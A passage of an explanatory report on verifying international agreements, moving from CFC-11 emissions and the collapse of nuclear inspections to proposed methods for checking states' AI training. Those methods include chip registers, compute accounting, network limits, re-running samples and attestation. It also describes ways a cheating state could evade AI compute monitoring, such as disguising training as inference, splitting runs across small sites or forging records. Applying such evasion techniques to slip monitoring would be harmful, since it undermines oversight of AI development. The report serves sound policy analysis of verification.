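Unusual winds could have produced part of the slowdown by changing how quickly CFC-11 reached the upper atmosphere. The team's simulations suggested that the true increase might therefore be up to 50 per cent smaller. But winds could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, CFC-11 also began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Faster leaks from old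 foam were unlikely, because the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years, so the remaining explanation was illegal production.

Later in 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, surveyed foam companies in China, and more than 85 per cent confirmed using CFC-11. In 2019 scientists used stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of eastern China, to estimate the region's emissions. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, put the increase in the region's emissions between 2008–2012 and 2014–2017 at 7,000 ± 4,000 tonnes a year, or 60 ± 40 per cent of the worldwide rise. Eastern China was clearly a source, but its share remains very uncertain.

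Emissions then fell quickly, to about 70,000 tonnes in 2018 and 52,000 in 2019, which was back to the level before the increase. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the drop. Montzka called the episode a major test that the protocol appeared to have passed, according to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado.

Publicity and Chinese enforcement probably deserve much of the credit, but Chipperfield and colleagues report that eastern China's emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 had already dropped around 2016 and 2017, before the discovery became public. Some plants may have closed by then, while foam makers kept using CFC-11 they had in stock.

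The extra emissions up to 2019 totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. Chipperfield and colleagues expect them to delay the ozone layer's recovery by five to 16 months worldwide, and by up to three years over Antarctica. The damage is limited because the violation ended within a few years. Even so, five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication, and a detection lag that long would be dangerous in many arms agreements.

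### Why the reports showed nothing

Governments report only what they know about and choose to disclose. An unlicensed plant does not appear in national production figures, whether the government is hiding it or has never found it. Christina Theodoridi of the Natural Resources Defense Council notes in *OZONE DEPLETING SUBSTANCES*, a briefing from the industry association EFCTC, that countries collect their data in different ways and do not always have a clear view of what happens within their borders.

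The stations could detect what the reports missed, but most are in remote places, chosen to measure the average state of the atmosphere. They can show that emissions have risen, but finding the source requires a station downwind that can measure the polluted air before it mixes into the wider atmosphere. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, coverage outside eastern China was too thin to locate where the rest of the extra CFC-11 came from.

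Researchers later found rising emissions of several other banned CFCs but could not say where they came from. In ETH Board's *Emissions of banned ozone-destroying chemicals increasing*, Stefan Reimann, one of the researchers, blames the monitoring network's "blind spots", which include some of the regions that produce the most fluorocarbons. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* describes another unexpected increase, in a chemical that developing countries may still use until 2030. Emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant, are also well above what countries report.

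China has since tightened its controls and introduced laboratory tests for CFC-11 in products. Members agreed in November 2025 to improve regional monitoring, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), and in 2026 the Multilateral Fund decided to pay for pilot projects. These are early steps, and at the same 2025 meeting members failed to agree on what to do about the chemicals they exempt as raw materials for other products, which are another possible source of unreported emissions.

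### Three checks that fail together

Redundancy means having several independent ways to do a job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Two checks are independent if the failure of one does not make the other more likely to fail.

Suppose three independent checks each catch half of all violations. The chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, so together they catch 87.5 per cent. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a single event, such as a government expelling all foreign inspectors, disables all three. The share they catch then falls to 0.8 × 87.5, or 70 per cent.

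| Number of checks | Violations caught if the checks are independent | Violations caught with a 20% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 70% |
| 4 | 94% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 79.9% |

Two independent checks catch as many violations as four with the shared weakness. Adding more checks with that weakness can never raise the share of violations caught (right-hand column) above 80 per cent, but halving the risk of shared failure raises it from 70 to 79 per cent for three checks. An organisation with money for one more check, whether on chemicals or on AI, should therefore ask what could disable the new check along with the existing ones.

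If the same government controls a country's production reports, customs records and factory inspections, one corrupt or careless ministry can make all three checks fail. The atmospheric stations were valuable because they did not depend on that government's cooperation.

The stations also belong to two separate networks, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and the other, AGAGE, by research institutes in several countries. The networks regularly compare their measurements, which agree on CFC-11 to within about half a per cent. After adding AGAGE's data to NOAA's, scientists confirmed the rise in emissions but lowered the estimate to about 10,000 tonnes a year. A satellite instrument also recorded the slowdown.

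However, the networks share some weaknesses. Both had too few stations near factories in many producing regions, so having two networks did little to help locate the missing sources. NASA, another American agency, is one of AGAGE's main funders, so a single round of US budget cuts could damage both.

### Payments that backfire

Rewarding countries for fixing a problem can give them a reason to make it worse first. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23. Destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits, worth about €117,000 at €10 each, which was far more than it cost. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that Russian plants had produced unprecedented amounts of waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying more of it. The European Union had stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

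The Multilateral Fund reduces this risk by paying the agreed costs of converting or closing factories, and it can withhold later instalments from countries that miss their targets. However, its payments cannot secure the compliance of people who don't receive them. In 1999 the fund agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC plants. The money gave the government and registered producers a reason to comply, but unlicensed producers could still profit from selling CFC-11 to foam makers because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

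The benefits of membership can also change. Donors may decide they are paying too much. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, American negotiators repeatedly said in 2025 that the previous funding round was too high. Poorer countries may find that phasing out HFCs costs more than they expected as demand for air conditioning grows. The trade limits give these countries a reason to stay even if aid falls, which is also a kind of redundancy.

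### Was ozone an easy problem?

Barrett credits the trade limits with much of the treaty's success, but the economics were also unusually favourable. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. Substitutes turned out to be affordable. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that meeting the original limits would cost the United States about $21 billion. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, so on those figures the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

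The main reply is that the treaty helped to create some of these conditions. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when there seemed to be no market for them, and resumed it in 1986 as international limits became likely. After governments signed the treaty, rival companies shared the cost of testing substitutes for toxicity, a saving similar to the one from mutual acceptance of data. Electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs, some cheaper than the old method. The original treaty required only a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, but governments moved to a full phase-out as alternatives improved and the evidence of damage grew. Edward Parson's 2003 history of the negotiations gives much of the credit to the treaty's expert panels, where engineers from industry worked together to identify which uses could be replaced.

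The reply is convincing about substitutes, since companies had little reason to develop them before governments threatened to restrict CFCs. But it does not account for the small number of producers or the large benefit to the United States of acting alone, both of which predated the treaty. Negotiators on fossil fuels have had neither advantage to the same degree. Almost every traded product takes energy to make, so trade limits as broad as Montreal's would also do far more harm to the countries imposing them.

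## What happens when inspections or treaties collapse?

The Montreal Protocol survived a serious violation, partly because its members still wanted it. Three nuclear agreements with much closer monitoring did not last, though undetected cheating did not end any of them. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, the INF Treaty ended in 2019, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

### The INF Treaty: caught but not stopped

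Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, ten years after the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed the last of their banned missiles. From then on each side relied on its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, known as national technical means.

According to American intelligence, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty let countries test missiles meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. Russia allegedly fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test could have been legal on its own, but not if both used the same missile.

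The United States complained privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, but it kept most of its evidence secret to protect its sources. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and in January 2019 it displayed the launcher and canister near Moscow. American officials did not attend, and nobody could have determined the missile's range from a static display.

Russia made accusations of its own, mainly that launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this, saying the base lacked the necessary software and equipment. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a cruise missile on land from the same family of launcher. The test made Russia's concern look more plausible, though it did not prove that the Romanian base had ever broken the treaty.

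The treaty's dispute commission met in 2016 and 2017 to discuss the charges but did not resolve them. In December 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the missile, but Russia had reportedly already begun to deploy it. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

Detection helped the United States persuade its NATO allies, who endorsed the accusation in December 2018, but it did not bring Russia back into compliance. The United States complained privately five years after the first reported test and left the treaty 11 years after that test. With an 11-year lag, a state in the earlier missile example would comply only if its discount factor were at least 0.94.

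The treaty gave its parties few options between talking and withdrawing. An agreed next step, such as a joint examination of the missile's fuel capacity, might have settled how far it could fly, but it would not have made the ban more attractive. Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that Russia's neighbours were free to build the kind of missiles the treaty banned, and Donald Trump later made the same complaint about China.

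### New START: limits without inspectors

The pandemic stopped New START inspections in 2020, and the two sides never resumed them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries openly wanted its defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's limits but stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then stopped sending its own.

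American intelligence could still monitor Russian forces without inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes State Department reports that found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. For 2024, the department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. The department relied on national technical means alone, and its judgement was too tentative to establish a violation.

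Inspectors might have missed such a small excess too, since they could check only a few missiles a year. But their visits gave analysts a tested baseline for their estimates. Dumbacher (2026), in *Nukes Without Limits?*, interviewed Michael Elliott, who represented the American military in the New START negotiations. Elliott expects that without inspections, intelligence estimates will widen into ranges and cautious commanders will ask for more weapons as a result.

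These commanders have reason to worry about how quickly warheads could be deployed. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load hundreds of nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months. Russia could also load its bombers quickly, and could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines.

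The treaty's expiry also ended the two countries' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Dumbacher warns that if an early-warning satellite now stops working, analysts could suspect that an attack has begun. The two countries also lost the commission where their officials regularly raised complaints.

In September 2025, Russia offered to keep New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good, but he let the treaty expire and called for a new one. A week after it expired, Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

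The offer of unverified limits was probably useful for a year or so, because each side had recent knowledge of the other's forces and a large build-up on submarines and land-based missiles would take time. It would become less useful as that knowledge aged. Some experts disagree and see no use in limits that nobody can verify.

Washington wants China in any new treaty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio put China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, up from the low 200s in 2020. China refuses to join because its arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. An equal cap at New START's level would let China more than double its force, which Washington is unlikely to want, while a cap near China's present level would hold it to a smaller force than the other two. Dumbacher notes that insisting on China's participation could be a "poison pill" for a deal with Russia.

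Russian and American negotiators agreed in February 2026 that arms talks should start soon. In late September the Kremlin was still calling them long overdue, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). Trump had just pressed for three-way talks during Xi Jinping's state visit, and the Kremlin said China had repeatedly declined to take part.

### Iran: how the inspectors lost sight of the uranium

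The 2015 Iran deal capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent and gave inspectors daily access to enrichment plants. They could also monitor uranium mills and the workshops that made the centrifuges used for enrichment. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site elsewhere, a dispute procedure had to finish within 24 days. Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, points to 16 consecutive IAEA reports verifying that Iran kept its commitments, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, an article in Al-Ahed News, which is sympathetic to Iran.

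The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 because Trump objected that its limits would expire and that it ignored Iran's missiles and support for armed groups, not in response to a violation that inspectors had found. Renewed American sanctions took away most of what Iran had gained from the deal, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. In February 2021 it also ended the deal's extra monitoring. The IAEA has not seen the centrifuge workshops since, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

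On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began. The agency had verified all but eight kilograms of this, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. IAEA guidelines call for checking such material every month, but by November 2026 nobody had checked it for 17 months.

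Several attempts to restore access failed. The dates below come from IAEA (2025) and from *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a summary of the agency's November report by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

| Step towards access | What ended it |
|---|---|
| September 2025: Iran and the IAEA agreed inspection procedures in Cairo | Iran terminated the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding information |
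| Autumn 2025: inspectors returned to many undamaged sites | The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped |
| 17 June 2026: Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum that envisaged diluting the enriched uranium in Iran under IAEA supervision | Trump declared it over on 8 July |

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had an agreed response to violations, known as snapback. A participant could report serious non-performance to the UN Security Council. After 30 days the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and six UN resolutions came back into force on 28 September, though Iran, Russia and China dispute the legality of their return.

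Snapback kept vetoes from blocking the return of UN sanctions, but it did not get inspectors back in. American sanctions had already done much of the economic damage, and Iran had just been bombed, so the threat of more sanctions gave it little new reason to comply. The Europeans also had to act before their right to use snapback expired that October.

### Unable to verify is not the same as diverted

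In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Britain, France, Germany and the United States argued that the agency's rules required the referral and that the board had delayed it for more than a year, according to the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

In its November report, the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, according to Arab News. Inspectors therefore cannot confirm where the uranium is or whether Iran has moved some of it to a weapons programme, but this does not mean they have found evidence of such a programme. The uranium could still be in the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored it, or at a secret enrichment plant.

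At the November board meeting, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The IAEA does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant near Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began.

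Iranian officials have given several conditions for IAEA access. In early November, Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not proceed under American threats to attack its nuclear sites (Los Angeles Times, *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On 15 November, a deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in an interview that the war must first end for good (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). Two weeks later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). The IAEA could meet only the last of these conditions, because it cannot end the war or stop American threats.

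Najafi also fears that attackers could use inspection data to choose targets, an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) replies that openness is the surest protection against attack, but Iranian leaders have good reason to doubt this because inspectors were working in Iran when the June 2025 strikes began.

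Fear of attack does not fully explain why Iran restricts inspections. Iran cut back monitoring four years before the June 2025 strikes. It has also refused access to the Tehran Research Reactor, which the strikes left undamaged and whose location is publicly known. Iran may be protecting secrets, bargaining with the access it still controls, or both.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has diverted material. A guilty state would refuse inspectors 95 per cent of the time. If an innocent state would refuse only 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises the chance of diversion to 70 per cent. If an innocent state expecting air strikes would refuse 80 per cent of the time, a refusal raises it only to 23 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a drawback of using force. The strikes on Iran damaged its known enrichment plants but also made its refusals much harder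 to interpret.

### What could have kept information flowing?

Longer notice periods would probably have made little difference. Members could leave New START with three months' notice and the INF Treaty with six, but Kyoto required a year's notice and Canada still left. Negotiators could instead require data exchanges and the protection of monitoring satellites to continue for a few years after a treaty ends. That might have helped when New START expired in February 2026. But Russia stopped its data exchanges while the treaty was still in force, so such a requirement would work only if both sides still wanted the information.

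Treaty design can do even less to stop governments from tying arms control to other disputes. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly kept nuclear talks separate from their other quarrels. Russia now rejects that approach and ties arms control to American policy on Ukraine. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

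In Iran, the declarations, inspections, seals and cameras all needed the government's permission, so they failed together. Commercial satellites, which did not need permission, kept working. Their images showed the IAEA regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and by October 2026 the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged plants. Satellites cannot weigh uranium inside a mountain, so any backup way of measuring it would have to survive an attack as well as a political dispute.

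The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "cooperative technical means", under which states would use satellites instead of inspectors to count one another's missile launchers and bombers. This would suit rivals that will not admit each other's officials, but they would still largely have to estimate how many warheads each missile carries, as they have since 2020.

Remote monitoring can detect an event without establishing its cause. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The test-ban monitoring network had detected two tiny seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the equivalent of 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can identify a possible nuclear test. According to the Arms Control Association, the network's director, Robert Floyd, said the data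 could not establish the cause with confidence. An on-site inspection might establish it, but the test-ban treaty that would allow one is still not in force.

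## What could states check about each other's AI development?

No instrument can detect from abroad whether a computer is training an AI model. The building that houses it looks from the outside like any other data centre, a warehouse of computers with cooling equipment and a large electricity supply. A state that wanted to check compliance with an agreement on AI would need declarations, inspectors and probably new equipment.

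Developers create a model in a training run, in which specialised chips repeatedly adjust billions of numbers called weights. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Most AI chips can do both, so a state can know that a rival owns chips without knowing how the rival uses them.

Suppose two rival states agree to declare every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) and to ban undeclared ones. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is plausible for Nvidia's H100 chip, a run of that size takes about 69 million chip-hours. Sixteen thousand chips could finish it in six months.

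Each state would need to know where the other's chips are, what they are running and whether any are at hidden sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in a similar way and point out that a state that cheats will exploit the weakest part of the system. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false reports about known data centres but only 30 per cent of secret data centres, that state will build a secret one, and its chance of being caught is 30 per cent.

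Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because chips are physical objects. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) group the methods for checking chips by how much the suspected state has to allow. Some, such as satellites, need little or no access, some need permission to enter, and others need rules about the hardware itself.

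### Counting the chips

The simplest place to start is a register of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that owners list every chip and its location, and report every sale. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips, compare a random sample with the register and install cameras to record any removals. If a state had moved 16,000 of its 100,000 registered chips to a secret site, a check for 20 registered chips chosen at random would find at least one missing 97 per cent of the time.

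Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for, and it misses any chip that was never registered. New chips would be easier to track than old ones, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips and inspectors could follow each one from there. Millions of chips are already in use, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty when they don't know how much material a country had at the start, because they can't then tell whether any is missing.

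States could also check a chip's location by having a server send it a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away, and timings from several servers can narrow its location to a general area. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. If a state extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand a determined government.

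### Looking for hidden sites

Satellite images can show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Infrared images can also help, because a data centre that runs day and night stays at a fairly steady temperature. Neither kind of image can reliably distinguish an AI data centre from one that stores bank records.

Electricity use narrows the search. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the 16,000 in the example would draw about 21. Only around 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts, few enough for intelligence agencies to investigate. But a state could divide its chips among 20 sites of about one megawatt each, and thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of data centres are that size. Training across distant sites used to be very inefficient, but developers are getting better at it. A state could also generate its own power,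 which wouldn't show up in data from the grid.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt is also improving by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so the same run would need only about five megawatts three years later. They therefore recommend tracking the chips, with the search for secret buildings as a backup.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are running. Baker and colleagues propose requiring operators to account for nearly all the time their chips spend working, much as nuclear safeguards inspectors account for a plant's uranium.

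Electricity meters can show how long the chips were on. It is harder to judge how long the declared work should have taken, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Depending on the task and the software, a chip may perform anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of the operations it theoretically could.

Suppose an operator declares a training run that used 50 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of the chips' theoretical maximum performance. If its engineers had secretly reached 50 per cent, the run took only 40 million chip-hours, which leaves 10 million for something else, about a seventh of what a banned run would need. If inspectors guarded against this by assuming that everyone reaches 50 per cent, an honest operator that managed only 40 would appear to be hiding 10 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help to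 reach the assumed level, which would reduce false alarms but would also teach a rival to train AI more efficiently.

Power readings might also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and inference 20 per cent. A cheat could disguise training as inference by running it at half speed, which doubles the time or the number of chips needed. A government might well accept the delay or the extra chips. Inspectors could make the disguise harder by reading the operator's code for a short period while recording the power use and network traffic it produces. Afterwards they would watch only the readings and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Researchers have identified workloads this way in experiments, but nobody was trying to fool them.

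### Watching the network

Training a large model requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging updates to it, whereas copies of a finished model can answer questions almost independently of one another. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent large training runs in data centres whose operators say they do only inference. The operators would group their chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each pod and a very slow one to the outside.

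States could check a limit on how fast pods of AI chips send data to each other, which would let the pods run a large model but make it impractical to train one across them. For a model with 100 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, one full update is 200 gigabytes. A pod limited to one megabyte a second could still produce more than 100,000 words a second, but sharing a single update would take over two days, and training needs many thousands of updates. Inspectors could verify the limit by checking the cables and installing cameras, without seeing the code.

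The limit would also block images and video, which are much larger than text. Developers can compress the updates, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that they can close the gap completely. A more serious problem would arise if companies changed how they train models and used most of their computation to have models write practice material for other models. That computation would look like inference, so the limit would not block it.

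A network tap records the traffic between servers or chips instead of restricting it, and inspectors compare the recordings with what the declared work should have produced. Taps between servers would have to handle around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so they could store only random samples. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but they would have to handle about ten times as much traffic, and manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such recordings that a cluster ran the declared work and nothing else.

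### Re-running a sample

If operators must account for every chip-hour, a state that wants to hide a training run has to declare it as something else. Inspectors can test for this by repeating some of the declared work. For training, the operator saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the data and settings. Inspectors pick an interval at random, rerun the computation from the saved weights and check whether the result matches the next saved set. For inference, they feed a sample of past questions to the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

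Suppose a data centre with 46,000 chips declares 100 million chip-hours of ordinary work every three months, in 10,000 blocks of equal size. In a share f of the blocks, the chips were really working on a banned training run. If inspectors re-run n blocks chosen at random, their chance of finding at least one false block is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of blocks falsely declared | Time needed to finish a banned run | Chance of detection per quarter, re-running 50 blocks | Re-running 300 blocks |
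|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 174 years | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 17 years | 40% | 95% |
| 5% | 3.5 years | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 10 months | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Re-running 50 blocks takes half a per cent of the data centre's computing time, or about 230 chips working continuously. A secret run slow enough to have a good chance of escaping detection would take many years. Spreading the run over 20 such data centres, with 1 per cent of the blocks at each, would bring the time back to ten months. But if inspectors re-ran 50 blocks at every site, they would almost certainly find at least one false block.

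The table assumes that false blocks always fail the test and honest blocks always pass, but neither is certain. If a skilled forger could get half the false blocks through, the chance of catching a 5 per cent cheat with 50 blocks would fall from 92 to 72 per cent. And if 1 per cent of honest blocks failed because chips do not always produce identical results, an honest operator would have a 40 per cent chance of at least one failure in any given quarter, so inspectors would have to treat a single mismatch as a reason to test further.

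Forgery is the less understood of the two problems. An operator might construct records that reproduce correctly for work it never did. It might also join records from separate runs, leaving errors only at the joins, which a random sample would probably miss. Baker and colleagues list possible defences, such as making operators start from verifiably random weights and applying quick tests that take little computation to every interval. They say that researchers have done only limited experiments and that it is unclear which defences would be enough.

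Random variation looks more manageable. Operators can remove most of it from inference with little overhead, and in some training experiments it was small compared with the signs of cheating.

Sampling also cannot find work that the operator left out of its declaration, or chips at an undeclared site, so it is worthwhile only alongside the chip count and the accounting of chip-hours. Inspectors need somewhere to re-run the sampled work. Because the weights and code are among a developer's most valuable secrets, the two states would have to build a data centre that both trust to report a pass or a fail and reveal nothing else.

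### Chips that vouch for themselves

In attestation, a chip produces a signed statement of what it has run. A feature called secure boot lets the chip start only with approved basic software, which then keeps a record. The record could show, for example, that a certain model was produced from certain code and data. This method could leave the smallest margin of error because inspectors would not have to infer what the chip ran from power use or network traffic.

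Both states would also have to trust the chip and whoever designed and manufactured it. Security features of this kind have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and a competitor's security technologies. Fixing a hardware flaw usually means replacing the chip. At $30,000 each, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

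A cheaper option is to put a small, secure computer next to each existing chip and seal both in a box that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. The small computer does not have to be fast, so engineers could keep it simple enough for both sides to examine. Researchers call designs like this flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. Inspectors would still have to find the existing chips to fit them with these devices.

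### Asking the people who work there

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's published list of GPT-4 contributors has 287 names, and Google's list for its first Gemini models has 1,254. Some of the people on a project that size would know about an undeclared training run, and so might the electricians and suppliers.

Employees can report a violation deliberately or reveal one by accident in an interview. Baker and colleagues suggest that employers regularly send staff to an office run by the inspectors, for visits of equal length, so that a visit would not mark anyone as an informer. Inspectors could show staff the parts of a declaration that concern their own work and ask whether those parts are true.

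If 300 people knew about a secret training run and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be 95 per cent. With 30 people, it would be 26 per cent. Real decisions would not be independent, because a government that frightened or persuaded one employee into silence would probably do the same to the rest. A state could also restrict the secret to a few carefully chosen people, which will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering. But whistleblowers can reveal a secret site that no sensor covers, and a programme to receive their reports needs no new technology.

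### How long would it take?

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and put into use. They rated a method's feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if it needed some invention that fewer than 200 experts could probably complete in a year.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | High | Under 1 year |
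| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on network connections | High | Under 2 years |
| Power and traffic patterns, with temporary access to code | High | Under 2 years |
| Chip location by signal timing | High | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| FlexHEGs | Medium | 2–5 years |

The paper's estimates are mostly low-confidence, and they assume worldwide political support comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its main argument is that states can make up for immature technology by granting more access. An inspector could read the code in a data centre today, but the equipment needed to provide the same assurance without showing anyone the code is years away.

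Scher and Thiergart wrote the study at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone and wants an international agreement to prevent it. MIRI therefore has an interest in showing that such an agreement could work, though Scher and Thiergart are frank about how much remains to be done. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the study adds that companies now sell more chips specialised for inference. These would probably be poor at training, but a determined state might still manage to train AI on them.

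Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. In principle, each layer, if complete, could verify an agreement by itself. The three that rely on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work. States could probably evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

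The six layers are less independent of each other in detecting hidden sites. Network taps and power meters can monitor only the buildings where they are installed. To cover secret data centres, those layers rely on tracking chips from the factory onward or on sealed equipment that blocks banned work, but neither method finds chips already sold. If the initial count missed 20,000 chips, several layers would all miss them.

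Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers can train models across many small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given number of chips can do, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. Under these assumptions, they judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. States would need to install simple, single-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and build a facility, verified by both sides, where they could run checks without exposing secrets. For AI in weapons, the group expected verification to remain limited even after five years.

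Harack and colleagues are thus more pessimistic about the present than Scher and Thiergart, mainly because they make different assumptions about access. Strong checks are possible soon if governments let foreign inspectors read their code. But a government that runs military work on the same chips will probably refuse, and then both sides have to wait until the verification technology is ready. The assumption that governments will refuse seems closer to how rivals have behaved over weapons.

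All three studies conclude that states could eventually verify rules on AI, though Baker and colleagues give no timetable. The studies are not fully independent, because Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the RAND one. Their conclusions are also judgements about mostly unbuilt designs. Spending so far has been tiny compared with the possible cost of replacing chips. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware methods more generally.

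### Borrowing from the nuclear inspectors

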